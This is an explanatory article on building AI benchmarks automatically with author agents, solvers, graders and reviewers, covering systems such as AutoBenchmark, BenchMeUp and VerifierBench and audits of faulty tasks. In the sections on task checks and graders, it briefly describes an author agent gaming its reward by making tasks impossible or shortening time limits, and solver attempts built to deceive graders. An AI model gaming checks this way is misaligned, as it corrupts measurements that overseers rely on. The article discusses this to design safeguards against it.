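# Generating benchmarks automatically with AI solvers and verifiers, and what human feedback adds

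## What an automated benchmark pipeline is and who does what in it

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of scoring them. Researchers use benchmarks to measure what AI models can do and to compare models. For most of the field's history, people wrote the tasks and answers by hand. An automated benchmark pipeline gives most of that work to an AI agent, which is a language model that can run code, search the web and edit files over many steps. The agent writes the tasks, other models attempt them, a reviewer looks for faults, and the agent revises. People can still choose what to measure or advise between revisions, and researchers have started to measure how much that helps.

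### The parts of a benchmark

Benchmark makers start with a construct, which is the ability they want to measure, such as research-level mathematics or repairing faulty software. They cannot observe this ability directly, so they write tasks that require it. Each task needs an instruction, an environment (the files, tools and time limits the model gets), a reference answer or other standard of correctness, and a grader, which is the program or model that scores an answer against that standard. The benchmark score is usually the average of the task scores.

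FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark from the research organisation Epoch AI, has these parts in a simple form. In its hardest section, Tier 4, a model receives one problem and can reason and run Python code within a limit of a million tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write). It then submits a short Python function that returns the answer, often a whole number. Under the rules in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a correct answer earns one point and a wrong or missing answer earns none. Epoch AI has made two of the 43 problems public and keeps the rest private.

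Tests of agents have more parts that can fail. Anthropic gives the example of a coding agent that receives tools, a task and a working environment, and builds software there. The grader then runs tests on the software. The environment has to contain everything the agent needs. Because there is no answer key, the tests have to accept every good solution and reject the bad ones.

### Why people want to automate the work

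A benchmark is saturated when models score so high that it no longer distinguishes them. FrontierMath Tier 4 reached that point fourteen months after its launch in July 2025. The best score at launch was about 5%, according to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI). Epoch AI wrote on its page of sample problems that AI might not solve some of them for decades. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of its new model, reported a score of 97.6%, which corresponds to 40 of the 41 private problems. Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. Later that month, LLM Reference's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, a leaderboard that copies Epoch AI's data, listed a later model, GPT-6.1 Sol, at 100%.

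The 5% and the 97.6% come from different versions of the test. In June 2026, Epoch AI corrected 12 of the original 50 problems and removed 7 others. This revision accounts for at most a third of the rise. At launch, all the models together had solved only three problems. Even if they had also solved the corrected versions of all 12 problems, their combined score on the new version would have been about 35%.

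Replacing such a test by hand is slow. Most Tier 4 authors were mathematics professors or postdoctoral researchers, and each spent some weeks on a small piece of research before turning it into a single problem with a checkable answer. One alternative is to use questions that nobody has answered. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) presents 68 open problems from the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who catalogues Erdős's problems, picked them for their importance and difficulty. GPT-6 Astra solved two. Using open problems works in mathematics because a computer can check a formal proof even when no person knows the solution, but most subjects have no such checker.

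Answers also tend to leak into later models' training data once people publish and discuss them, and Epoch AI expects this to happen to the Erdős problems too. A high score may then reflect memory. OpenAI worried about this with ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software vulnerabilities into working attacks, so it built a fresh version from vulnerabilities of the previous three months. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on the original and 39% on the fresh version, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 78.5% and 5.5%. The newer vulnerabilities may be harder, so the drop is not a measure of leakage. A fresh set is still the most direct check for leakage, so people have to keep making new ones.

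Building a benchmark also takes a lot of work. Bouzenia and Pradel (2026), in *BenchMeUp*, list the steps for software benchmarks: find suitable cases, prepare an environment in which each one runs, establish the expected outcome, and check that all of it is correct. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Autoresearch*, add that makers repeat the whole cycle, fixing bugs and looking for ways to make the tasks harder when they turn out too easy, and that no single method works for every kind of benchmark. Funders have begun to pay for this work directly, and Sala, in *The Art & Science of Benchmarking Agents*, describes a $3 million grant programme for it. Public benchmarks also leave out much of what people need to test. *Benchmark Factory* (2026) is motivated by software teams that want to test coding agents on their own private code, where having experts check every task is hard to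 repeat for each team.

How much time an agent saves depends on how much checking is left for people. *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework* (2026) reports a benchmark of 100 test cases that took about four to five days to generate, including one to two days of human review. The reviewers could skip the details of each solution because the expected solutions had already passed formal verification. Reviewers of open-ended research tasks can't take this shortcut. Automation also doesn't make the tests cheaper to run. One pass through the 68 Erdős problems cost roughly $20,000, and a pipeline that tries out its tasks after every revision adds the cost of another pass each time.

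### The roles

The work divides into six roles. One model can fill several of them, and papers use different names for the same job.

| Role | What it does | Other names |
|---|---|---|
| Author agent | Designs the benchmark, writes the tasks, environments and graders, and revises them | proposer, challenger, research agent, meta-agent |
| Solver | Attempts the tasks; its results go back to the author agent | solver agent |
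| Held-out solver | Attempts the tasks; the author agent never sees its results | external solver |
| Grader | Scores a solver's answer to one task | answer judge, verifier |
| Quality reviewer | Judges the benchmark itself: whether the tasks are sound, solvable and relevant to the construct | benchmark judge, verifier |
| Human director | Decides what to build, or advises on how to build and revise it | developer in the loop |

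The author agent usually makes the tasks from papers, records or code, called the grounding material. It also writes a worked answer, called the reference solution, to show that the task is solvable and that the grader will accept that answer. The pipeline saves each version of the benchmark, and the checkpoint is the version that the next revision starts from.

An author agent that keeps revising tasks against the same two models may produce tasks that exploit those models' quirks. Held-out solvers, which are models outside the revision loop, help detect this. If they also do poorly on a task, its difficulty is more likely to be general. A related property is discrimination, which is how well a task separates stronger models from weaker ones. A task that every model fails doesn't separate them at all.

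Human directors can give more or less direction. A one-sentence direction states an aim and leaves the rest to the agent. A detailed direction is a full specification with chosen grounding material. Mid-run direction is advice the director gives between revisions, after seeing how the solvers did.

The word "verifier" covers two of these jobs. In *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (Dücker, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), a verifier grades an agent's work against a list of written criteria. *Autodata* (Kulikov, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) has a single "verifier/judge" that scores the solvers' answers and also checks the question, the reference answer and the scoring criteria. Li and colleagues use the word both for the program that grades submissions and for the model that reviews the benchmark. "The verifier accepted it" can therefore mean that a solver got a task right or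 that the task was worth setting. Neither implies the other, because a grader can correctly apply an answer key that is wrong.

### One task over three rounds

An invented example shows why a pipeline needs both. Suppose the construct is the ability to notice when data need correcting before use. The author agent writes a task in which the solver receives thirty daily river gauge readings for April and has to report the month's average water level, measured from the gauge's position on 1 April. The readings average 208 centimetres. However, technicians moved the gauge down by 12 centimetres early on 11 April, so the last twenty readings are each 12 centimetres too high, and the correct average is 200 centimetres.

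In round one, the instruction mentions the move and its size, and all ten solver attempts return 200. The task is too easy, and it doesn't measure the intended construct because the solver only has to subtract.

In round two, the author agent moves the information from the sentence in the instruction to a maintenance log. The instruction points to the log, but the agent never copies the file into the solvers' environment. Nine attempts return 208. In the tenth, the solver treats an overnight rise of 12 centimetres as a gauge fault, though rain would explain it equally well, and returns the correct answer, 200, by luck. The score falls from 100% to 10%.

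In round three, the sixty files include the log. Its entry for 11 April gives the gauge's height above sea level before and after the move, 31.42 and 31.30 metres, but doesn't mention the readings. A careful analyst could work out the answer from these files, but the solver still returns 208 in nine attempts. In one attempt, it finds the entry, corrects the later readings and returns 200.

The score is 10% whether or not the log is missing, so it can't distinguish an impossible task from a hard but fair one. A quality reviewer who compares the instruction with the list of files will notice the missing log immediately. The record of the one successful attempt also helps, because it shows a guess if the log was missing and reasoning if it was there. Running the reference solution in the solvers' environment also exposes the missing log, but only if the solution works out the answer from the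 files, since a script that just prints 200 would pass either way.

Li and colleagues point out that broken tasks, requirements that nobody can meet, faulty graders and invented sources can all produce the same low scores as real difficulty. An author agent that gets credit only when solvers fail can easily earn it by making the tasks impossible. In the gauge example, a pipeline that selected tasks on low scores alone would have counted the missing log as a large improvement.

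People make these mistakes too. *Establishing Best Practices in Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* found that the grader of τ-bench, a well-known agent benchmark, counted empty responses as successes, and that faults in tasks or scoring can distort an agent's measured performance by up to 100% in relative terms. The June 2026 revision of FrontierMath addressed errors in 42% of its problems, all of which expert mathematicians had written and vetted. In the audit behind that revision, according to QbitAI, two AI models picked out suspicious problems and mathematicians then rechecked them one by one.

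### How the method developed

People were writing questions to find models' mistakes before there were AI agents. On Dynabench, a platform that Facebook's AI researchers opened in 2020, they tested their questions on a live model as they wrote. *AutoBencher* (2024) used a language model to search for hard question sets, and warned users to check the questions by hand before drawing conclusions. *BenchAgents* (2024) divided the work among separate agents for planning, writing, checking and evaluation, and let a developer give feedback along the way. In July 2026, Kulikov and colleagues added solvers to the writing process with Autodata, in which an agent keeps rewriting a question until a strong solver does clearly better on it than a weak one. AutoBenchmark followed in October 2026, from some of the same researchers at FAIR, Meta's AI research laboratory.

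Li and colleagues' AutoBenchmark extends this loop from single questions to whole benchmarks for research agents. The author agent starts with a file of general rules, plus a human direction if there is one. It defines what the benchmark should measure, gathers sources, and produces ten tasks with environments, grading criteria and reference solutions. Two solvers attempt every task, and a quality reviewer judges the benchmark on five criteria. The author agent can read files of the scores, attempts and reviews before it revises. The cycle runs ten times, and the accepted version with the lowest solver score so far becomes the checkpoint. Held-out solvers measure difficulty separately. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 serves as author agent, one of the two solvers, grader and quality reviewer. The benchmarks were much harder when a person gave the agent a detailed direction than when it had one sentence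 or no direction.

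## Choosing what to measure and writing the tasks

The author agent starts by deciding what the benchmark should measure, because if it picks a task format first, it can end up measuring whatever that format makes easy to grade. Reviewers and solver scores can expose a bad task later, but they don't show what to test instead.

### What an AutoBenchmark submission contains

For each revision, Li and colleagues start a fresh author agent in a container (an isolated software environment) with a terminal, a file editor and access to public web pages. The agent can read its brief, any sources the researchers supply, and the earlier versions with their feedback. It can't call other models, start the solvers or run its own tasks, so it has to judge in advance how hard a task will be.

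Every submission includes a specification in which the agent names the construct, explains its scientific value and sets the benchmark's scope. The agent also predicts a result, argues that the tasks are feasible, and lists the threats to validity, which are reasons a score might not reflect the construct. Reviewers can check the prediction against the actual result. If the agent expects low scores and the solvers answer everything correctly, the tasks probably don't require what the agent thought they did.

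The agent also has to compare at least three materially different designs, and rewordings of the same quiz don't count. If the construct is the ability to judge an author's reply to a reviewer, the solver could give a verdict on each criticism in one design, choose the better of two replies in another, and identify what experiment is still missing in a third.

For every source, the agent keeps a copy of the file and records its origin, retrieval time, licence terms and SHA-256 hash. A hash is a short code computed from a file's contents, and a matching hash shows that the file hasn't changed since the agent saved it. Someone still has to read the file to check whether it supports the agent's claims. When the agent generates data itself, it has to keep the program, settings and random seed it used.

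Each task has its own folder containing the instruction, the files for the solver (the assets), a reference solution, the grading criteria and a private reference answer. Each criterion has a weight and can be a yes-or-no question, a rating on a scale or a number. Li and colleagues forbid criteria that look for a required phrase, reward a certain length or target a particular model. A solver could meet the first two by adjusting its wording, and the third would make the task hard for only one model.

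### The three AutoBenchmark topics

Li and colleagues chose three topics, one each for proposing ideas, running experiments and assessing research.

**Graveyard Bench** tests whether a model avoids proposing research ideas that have already failed. These ideas are tempting because they leave no confirming papers behind and can look unexplored. They come from a catalogue of medical practices that later trials overturned, the ClinicalTrials.gov registry, and the Reproducibility Project: Psychology, which repeated published experiments. As Li and colleagues describe the task, the solver receives a neutral research goal and proposes ten hypotheses, marking each as previously refuted or not. It fails if it proposes the hidden failed idea without marking it as refuted.

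The sample task in their appendix works differently. It gives the solver both the idea, providing farming households in rural Asia with lockable pesticide boxes to reduce self-poisoning, and the 2017 trial that tested it in Sri Lanka. The solver must decide whether the evidence refutes the idea, after reading in the instructions that a plausible mechanism doesn't outweigh a large trial that found no effect. This tests how well a model reads a trial report after a strong hint, but it can't show whether the model would have proposed the idea itself.

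The answer key is debatable too. The poisoning rate with the boxes was 0.93 times the rate without them (95% confidence interval 0.80 to 1.08), so the data are compatible with a reduction of up to 20%. A careful solver could choose "inconclusive", one of the three permitted answers, and lose points because the key requires "refuted".

**SilentTrain Bench** tests whether a model can repair a bug that makes a training run worse without raising an error. Li and colleagues supplied a published collection of silent errors, along with the change histories of widely used libraries, such as PyTorch, and smaller research projects. In one task, the program omits part of the loss (the quantity training should reduce) from the total it reports.

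In the benchmark the agent built with mid-run direction, the solver gets a complete code repository and has to reproduce the fault, fix it and run a command that shows the fix works. A hidden test then runs on the repaired code, and a model grades the patch and the log. A good explanation without a working repair doesn't pass. Of the three benchmarks, this one ties the score most closely to the construct, because running the code shows whether its behaviour has changed.

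**Rebuttal Bench** tests whether a model can tell if the authors' reply answers a reviewer's criticism. The reviews and replies come from two research datasets and from the public review files of the machine learning conference ICLR and the journals *Nature Communications* and *eLife*. The solver labels each criticism as resolved, partially resolved, not resolved or deflected. It also names the kind of evidence the authors gave and any tactic they used to avoid the reviewer's request.

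The sample task uses a paper on the red nucleus, a brain region involved in movement. The reviewer had three concerns. For the first, the authors used a weaker method of tracing nerve cells than the one the reviewer wanted. For the second, they expanded their discussion. For the third, they admitted that they lacked the technical ability to make the required muscle recordings. The answer key marks the first two concerns as partially resolved and the third as not resolved. The reviewer wrote in the second round that the answers were satisfactory, but the instruction forbids the solver to treat this as proof that the concerns were resolved.

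The rule stops solvers from copying the reviewer's verdict. But the author agent wrote the answer key, so what counts as resolved depends on that agent's standard. The reviewer may have accepted the paper despite a remaining gap, in which case the key and the reviewer are both right. If the reviewer had good scientific reasons to accept the weaker method, a solver that recognises those reasons loses points. A specialist would have to check the key to tell these cases apart.

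### Four starting points

People supplied the topics above, but an author agent can also start from a short request, developers' documents, existing code, or general rules alone.

*Benchmark Everything Everywhere All at Once* (Xiong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents BenchHarness, a system that generates a benchmark from just a few sentences about the ability to test and a target number of questions. One example request is to test whether a model can follow a particular speaker while other people talk. The system splits the request into one to three subtasks, searches existing datasets for suitable material and drafts a plan for using each dataset. For each picture, text or recording, it considers two or three possible questions, develops one and reviews it.

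For a benchmark on animals, for example, the agent started from a photograph of a German Shepherd, labelled with its breed. It looked up the breed's history and found that these dogs used to keep flocks inside the boundaries of their grazing land. It then wrote a question about dividing herding duties between the dog and its handlers. To answer, a model has to recognise the breed and know what work it did with flocks.

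Xiong and colleagues built 16 benchmarks of 200 questions each, using GPT-6.1 Sol as the author agent. Human reviewers checked all 3,200 answers with help from the same model and found 59 faulty questions. The reviewers may have missed errors that the model made both as author and as assistant.

Splitting the request into subtasks produced questions that better tested the requested ability, according to two models that rated them. When Xiong and colleagues removed this step for three benchmarks, the rating fell from 100 to 68.8 out of 100 on the one where speech and text both suggest a wrong reading of a photograph. It fell from 99.5 to 87.1 and from 99.2 to 95.8 on the other two. One of the two judges was again GPT-6.1 Sol, but a preference for its own work wouldn't easily explain the drop, since it wrote the questions both with and without the step.

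On six benchmarks that allowed a comparison, models scored 80% to 100% on the original questions and 5.8 to 72.7 percentage points lower on the new ones. GPT-6.1 Sol still scored between 91.5% and 98.5% on the seven benchmarks that combine images and text, while the much smaller Qwen3-VL-8B scored between 23% and 58%. These benchmarks therefore separate weak models from strong ones but leave the strongest models little room to score higher. A plain request is suitable when labelled data already exist and the user wants to compare mid-range models quickly.

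**Developers' documents.** Companies often need to test agents on work that no public dataset covers. *Continuous Benchmark Generation for Evaluating Enterprise-scale LLM Agents* (Saxena, Maurya and colleagues, 2025) describes such a case at Microsoft, where developers were moving software services to a new platform. They had migrated 11 services by hand, taking an average of 20 to 25 weeks for each. The record of their code changes mixed the migration with bug fixes and new features, so it could not serve as an answer key as it stood.

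The researchers therefore separated what to test from how to test it. Developers write a short document for each kind of change, such as converting file paths from Windows to Linux. The pipeline then searches real code changes for those that match each document, using keywords from the document or search patterns written by a language model. The matching changes become the reference answers, and the pipeline discards the rest. When the requirements change, a developer edits the document and runs the pipeline again.

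Saxena and colleagues tried this with 137 documents and four services, but don't report how many tasks resulted. Everything the pipeline selected was also in benchmarks that developers had made by hand from the same services, but it found only 25% to 67% of what those benchmarks contained. Some of the gap may be because the developers' first version included obsolete files. At 25%, the benchmark could still miss many of an agent's failures. The scoring also compares an agent's edits with the developers' edits line by line, so it can penalise a correct solution written differently. This approach suits organisations whose requirements keep changing and whose staff already write migration guides or manuals.

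**Code repositories.** *BenchmarkAnything* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2026) turned open-source projects into test programs for processor designs. Although the programs test processors rather than AI models, the work shows what an agent can do given plenty of code and a clear standard of success. People supplied the requirements and the acceptance rules. The agent searched for projects, installed their dependencies, compiled them and found input data. When a build failed, a second agent read the error messages and suggested a repair, and the first agent tried again. A program passed if it was self-contained, ran without crashing and ran long enough to measure.

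The agents converted 93% of the projects they retrieved, and the collection has 272 programs from 14 fields. Each program took about 30,000 tokens on average, or roughly 8 million in total. SPEC CPU2017, the standard collection for this purpose, has 23 programs and took more than a decade to create. Two processor designs that were nearly tied on SPEC CPU2017 differed clearly on the new collection.

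A test program only has to run, so it needs no answer key. A repository task for an AI agent also needs a known fault or a required change, and a test of the result. BenchMeUp builds such tasks from a written specification, which Bouzenia and Pradel revised up to six times after feedback from model judges. Acceptance rules can also unintentionally narrow what a benchmark measures. Sun and colleagues' rules exclude programs that run several threads at once or depend heavily on a network, and they acknowledge the resulting selection bias. Repositories are a good starting point when the benchmark is meant to test working code and a program can check the outcome.

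**Free choice.** In one AutoBenchmark run, the agent received only the general rules and chose the scientific field, the construct and the design. It produced ten tasks that were close to saturated. On the selected version, Muse Spark 1.1 scored 90 out of 100, and Claude Opus 5, a held-out solver, scored 98. A single run gives little evidence of how much the results of free choice vary. For now, free choice is more useful for finding out what an agent can design alone than for producing a benchmark that people need.

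| Starting point | What the agents built | What people supplied | Reported construction cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request (Xiong and colleagues) | 16 benchmarks, 3,200 questions | A few sentences and a target size for each | None |
| Developers' documents (Saxena and colleagues) | Migration tasks from four services; number not given | 137 documents and past code changes | None |
| Code repositories (Sun and colleagues) | 272 processor test programs | Requirements and acceptance rules | About 30,000 tokens per program |
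| Free choice (Li and colleagues) | One benchmark, ten tasks | General rules | None |

*DRBench Pro* (2026), a benchmark for agents that research a question and write a report, cost $1,610.61 in model calls for 144 cases, or about $11 each. About 80% of that went to mapping the facts around each topic before any questions were written. These figures cover only the 48 topics that the researchers selected from 240. At the same rate, mapping all 240 would have cost about $6,500.

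The form of the source material also affects the resources needed to build a benchmark. In *Embodied-BenchForge* (2026), agents built benchmarks for AI that acts in physical settings, using between 8.9 and 14.6 million tokens per 10,000 questions. They needed 38 minutes for the benchmark made from driving records, which were already well structured, and 160 minutes for the slowest one, where organising the evidence alone took 65 minutes. These figures exclude running solvers on the finished questions and the time people spent writing the requests or checking the results.

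### Memorised and shallow tasks

An author agent that needs an example of a silent training bug is likely to choose a famous one, such as forgetting to clear the gradients when training a neural network in PyTorch. Gradients are the computed directions for adjusting the model, and programmers normally have to clear them before each step. Otherwise, old gradients add to new ones and training goes wrong without an error message. This bug fits SilentTrain Bench's description exactly, but it's also a standard beginner's mistake.

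Li and colleagues show one draft that contained this bug and another well-known one, in which the program discards an incomplete batch of data and ends up training on nothing. The quality reviewer noted that the solvers had probably memorised both from public programming forums. Muse Spark 1.1 scored 100% on the tasks and the much weaker Muse Glimmer scored at least 87.5%, so the scores hardly separated the two models.

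A well-known bug can still make a useful task. The later version of SilentTrain Bench also includes a training run that finishes without processing any data, but in that version the solver has to find the cause in a complete repository and demonstrate a repair. Taking bugs from real change histories also helps, since most of them never appear in tutorials. However, the histories are public, and a model may have seen the original fix during training. Memorization is less of a problem for Graveyard Bench, because knowing which ideas have failed is part of what it should measure, as long as the solver has to recall the failure without a hint.

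A task can also be new to the solver and still be too shallow. The agent drafted a task to test whether solvers notice when a reply to a reviewer avoids the criticism, and predicted that the baseline models would score below 60%. But a file of supposedly neutral evidence included a note that the authors' table lacked two models the reviewer had asked for. The solvers could read the answer in the note instead of comparing the request with the table, and they scored near the maximum. Making the papers longer or the subject more technical wouldn't have helped while the note was there.

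In Xiong and colleagues' BenchHarness, the agent checks for this problem when it revises a benchmark. For each piece of advice on writing harder questions, it constructs the easiest question that still follows the advice. If that question lacks the intended difficulty, the agent has to tighten the advice or drop it. The same check would have been useful for Graveyard Bench. A specification that only requires testing whether a model can recognise a failed idea allows the pesticide task, where the solver receives the idea and the trial together. To rule that out, the specification would have to require the solver to come up with the ideas itself.

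## Checking that tasks run, can be solved and are graded correctly

Solver attempts use the most compute in each revision, but they give the author agent little useful information if a file is missing or the grader rejects the right answer. A pipeline can catch many of these faults beforehand with checks that use much less compute.

### AutoBenchmark's checks before the solvers run

AutoBenchmark starts with a program that reads the submitted files without running them. It checks that every required task appears exactly once, that the grading criteria follow the required format, and that the stored sources match their recorded hashes. It also compares the protected files with the originals, byte for byte, including the script that launches the grader, the prompt for the model that scores the answers, the time limits, and the rule for combining the criteria into one score. The author agent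 decides what a good answer contains, but it can't change how the grader runs. If it could, it might lower the solvers' scores just by shortening the time limit.

The program also rejects any later version in which the agent has changed an instruction but not the grading criteria or the reference answer. If the agent changed the date in the first version of the gauge task from 11 to 16 April and kept the readings, the correct average would rise from 200 to 202 centimetres, and the old answer key would mark correct solvers wrong. The rule is crude, since it also blocks the correction of a typing error.

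Next, the pipeline runs the author agent's reference solution in the container that the solvers will use, and the real grader scores the result. The version goes on to the solvers only if the grader runs without error and gives at least 0.9 out of 1. In the pesticide task from Graveyard Bench, the weights of the five criteria add up to 5.9. The yes-or-no criterion on citing the supplied evidence has a weight of 1, so a reference solution that fails it can score at most 4.9 out of 5.9, or 0.83. To pass, a reference solution must therefore meet both yes-or-no criteria and can lose only a few marks on the rating scales.

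If a version fails, a new session of the author agent receives a report of the failed check and the defect, and the agent may fix only that defect. Li and colleagues allow at most ten submissions in each round.

### What a working reference solution can't show

A passing reference solution shows that the grader accepts the intended answer, but not that a solver could find that answer without being given it. A script that only prints the answer would pass, as with the gauge task. So would a solution that matches a debatable answer key, such as the one for the pesticide task.

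In one AutoBenchmark run, the fifth version of Rebuttal Bench, built with detailed direction, passed the reference-solution check. Muse Spark 1.1 then scored 47.4 on it, the lowest score in the run up to that point. A quality reviewer rejected the version for failing the feasibility criterion, which requires that a stronger agent could solve the tasks with the supplied material. The reviewer was a model and may have been wrong, but the reference-solution check could not have detected such a problem.

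Benchmarks made by people have the same weakness. SWE-Bench Pro consists of 731 tasks in which an agent changes a real code repository and hidden tests grade the change. OpenAI's July 2026 audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) call a task valid if every solution that satisfies the instruction passes and every other solution fails. They repaired or removed 480 tasks because of faults in the instructions, tests and grading set-up, and didn't change any reference solutions.

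In one of these tasks, the instruction told the solver to fall back on the name of an application's folder. Two solvers did so and reported "Sample.app". The hidden test expected "Sample", because the reference solution removes the ".app" ending, a step the instruction never mentioned. The reference solution passes this test every time, so running it can't reveal the fault. Unstated requirements like this were the main fault in 141 of the 480 tasks.

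The 480 tasks make up 66% of the benchmark, more than twice OpenAI's estimate. However, 228 of them needed only changes to the files that run the tests or a note about the environment. Excluding those leaves 252 tasks, or 34% of the benchmark, which is close to OpenAI's estimate even though the two audits used different criteria.

To check a rewritten instruction, Dan and colleagues gave it to a second engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the reference solution. They kept the instruction only if this engineer's solution passed the hidden tests, which showed that someone could solve the task without knowing the answer. The review was labour-intensive, taking 23 engineers 404 hours. A pipeline could instead use a model that hasn't seen the answer, but the model's failure wouldn't show that the task can't be solved.

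### What BenchMeUp's tasks were like on inspection

Bouzenia and Pradel's BenchMeUp runs more checks at this stage than AutoBenchmark does. They used it to build four kinds of software task: repairing bugs, writing tests that reproduce a reported problem, choosing compiler settings that make a program faster, and fixing warnings from a code analysis tool.

To create a bug-repair task, an agent takes a past code change that fixed a bug and added a test for it, and separates the fix from the test. BenchMeUp then confirms that the test fails on the faulty program, passes with the fix, and fails again when the fix is removed. It also confirms that the grading scripts reject an empty answer.

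BenchMeUp repeats these steps in a fresh container instead of relying on the agent's own report. More than half of the finished tasks, 108 of 198, had failed this check at least once before the agents fixed them. The most common cause was a build that depended on something the agent had left behind in its own container.

The target was 200 tasks, 50 of each kind. BenchMeUp built 198 and packaged 196 for use through a common set of commands. On average, finding and building a task took 36 minutes and cost $0.79 in model calls. The cost was low because a cheap model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, did the building. When Bouzenia and Pradel had Claude Opus 5 build tasks of three of the four kinds, the cost rose to about $10 per task, while the time fell from about 25 minutes to 9.

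They then wrote scripts to compare every task with its source, the specification and the expected outcome. Of BenchMeUp's 198 tasks, 180 (91%) met all the criteria. Codex, OpenAI's general coding agent, delivered 200 tasks from the same specifications, and only 10 met them all. A stronger model did BenchMeUp's searching and planning, but that can't explain the whole gap. The same cheap model built the tasks in both systems, and only 30 of the 91 Codex tasks that had all their files could be built in a clean environment.

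Bouzenia and Pradel also inspected 40 tasks by hand, ten of each kind, and judged 37 valid. The three invalid tasks were all among the ten that asked for a test that reproduces a reported problem. In two of them, the agent had written its own description of the problem instead of using the original report. In the third, the reference test exercised a part of the code unrelated to the report. All three had passed the checks in the fresh container, which can confirm that a test fails before a code change and passes after it, but not that the test and the description concern the same problem.

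Six of the 40 tasks had another fault, in the command that combines the test results into a verdict. In one case, the command reported success whenever no test failed, even if no test had run. The agents had written these commands, and running them in the fresh container only confirmed that they gave the outcomes specified in the plan. Tasks can also stop working after they pass. Seven packaged tasks were unusable when Bouzenia and Pradel ran existing tools on them, in some cases because outside software had since changed.

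### Answers known by construction

In some subjects, a task's author can choose the answer first and build the task around it. *A2utoLPBench* (Ren, Han and colleagues, 2026) does this for linear programming, which means finding the largest or smallest value of a weighted sum of variables under linear constraints. Its generator picks a solution and then derives a problem for which that solution is provably the best.

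A small case shows how. Choose the solution x = (2, 1), the multipliers y = (1, 1), and a matrix A with the rows (1, 1) and (1, 2). Multiplying A by x gives the limits b = (3, 4). Multiplying the transpose of A by y gives the costs c = (2, 3). The problem is then:

minimise 2x₁ + 3x₂
subject to x₁ + x₂ ≥ 3, x₁ + 2x₂ ≥ 4, and x₁, x₂ ≥ 0.

Written as a word problem, the task is to find the lowest cost of buying at least three bolts and four washers for a workshop. A small bag costs $2 and holds one of each, and a large bag costs $3 and holds one bolt and two washers. Two small bags and one large bag meet both needs exactly and cost $7. If the workshop buys x₁ small bags and x₂ large bags, it needs x₁ + x₂ ≥ 3 for the bolts and x₁ + 2x₂ ≥ 4 for the washers. Adding these constraints gives 2x₁ + 3x₂ ≥ 7, and the left side is the total cost in dollars, so $7 is the minimum.

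Each multiplier is the number of times its constraint is added, here once. Setting c = Aᵀy makes the left side of the sum equal to the cost. The proof works for any size as long as no multiplier is negative, because every permitted x′ then satisfies c·x′ = y·Ax′ ≥ y·b = c·x. In the version used by Ren and colleagues, the solver maximises under upper limits, which reverses the inequality. The numbers above still give 7.

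A language model writes each problem as text. The published set has 256 problems in eight sizes, from 2 variables and 3 constraints up to 40 of each. A standard solver reproduced all the answers. DeepSeek-V4 solved every problem at the small sizes and 8.3% at the largest. New random seeds produce new problems for a fraction of a cent each with a cheap model, so leaked answers matter much less than in a fixed benchmark.

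The proof covers only the numbers. Ren and colleagues check the text by confirming that every number appears in it. This check would miss the error if the model had written "at most" instead of "at least" in the workshop problem. The cheapest choice would then be to buy nothing, for $0, but the answer in the key would still be $7.

A task with a correct answer key can also fail to measure what it is meant to measure. In every problem from this generator, the chosen solution meets each limit exactly, so a solver that misreads "at least" as "exactly" still gets the right answer, which is 7 in this example. Adding constraints that the solution meets with room to spare could expose the mistake, and giving them a multiplier of zero would keep the proof valid.

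The method suits tasks in which the author can plant what the solver has to find. For example, an author who adds 12 centimetres to twenty river readings knows the true average. Rebuttal Bench can't work this way, because deciding whether a reply resolves a criticism takes scientific judgement.

### Graders that are too strict or too lenient

*VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how well agents write graders for tasks with many correct solutions. For each of 222 tasks from six existing benchmarks, an agent received the same instruction and environment that a solver would get, and wrote a program to pass or fail any attempt. Solvers had to call the right tools, make the correct change to an environment (for example, to a customer's booking), or repair code.

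Yin and colleagues then ran each grader on hidden attempts, 4,993 in total. The 1,566 correct attempts included alternative solutions as well as the standard one. The 3,427 incorrect attempts ranged from incomplete work to work designed to deceive the grader. A grader's score is the percentage of correct attempts it accepts plus the percentage of incorrect attempts it rejects, minus 100. A perfect grader scores 100, and one that always gives the same verdict scores 0.

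Nineteen models using the same agent software scored between 10.6 and 62.1. The best, GPT-6 Astra, rejected 94.6% of incorrect attempts but accepted only 67.4% of correct ones. Every model was better at rejecting incorrect attempts than at accepting correct ones. On average, the graders accepted 79.2% of correct attempts at tool-calling tasks, 40.2% at code repairs, and 27.7% at tasks that change an environment.

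Graders that failed every attempt at their task accounted for 88% to 96% of the wrongful rejections in the detailed records of nine models. In one banking task, the agent wrote a list of permitted tools but left out a harmless lookup that the rules allowed, so the grader rejected all nine correct attempts. The agent's own test solution didn't use the lookup, and the agent submitted the grader without seeing it accept a complete solution.

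AutoBenchmark's reference-solution check would catch a grader like this, because the reference solution would fail too, but it would miss a grader that accepts the reference solution and rejects every other correct one. To catch that, the pipeline also has to test correct solutions that differ from the reference.

*Veritas* (Zhang, Bai et al., 2026), which shares three authors with VerifierBench, found the same tendency. Even with its improved method, the generated graders accepted only 45% of the reference solutions on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. The official graders there more often made the opposite mistake of accepting wrong solutions.

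Part of the remedy was to give the agent nine short rules, such as to check outcomes instead of implementation details and to make each test as loose as possible while still separating correct solutions from incorrect ones. On one set of customer service tasks, agreement between generated and official graders was 0.79 with these rules and 0.25 without them, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Zhang and colleagues had also used those tasks to develop the method, so the benefit may be smaller elsewhere.

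They also checked the official graders, including whether each one accepts the reference solution, accepts some attempts and rejects others, and gives the same verdicts in three repeated runs. They then deleted one of the grader's tests at a time to see whether any verdict changed. If none did, the attempts were too similar to show whether that test works. Yin and colleagues used similar checks and dropped 45 of their original 267 tasks because of faulty official graders or answer keys. These included all 37 tasks from Terminal-Bench, 35 of them because the grader counted skipped tests as passed.

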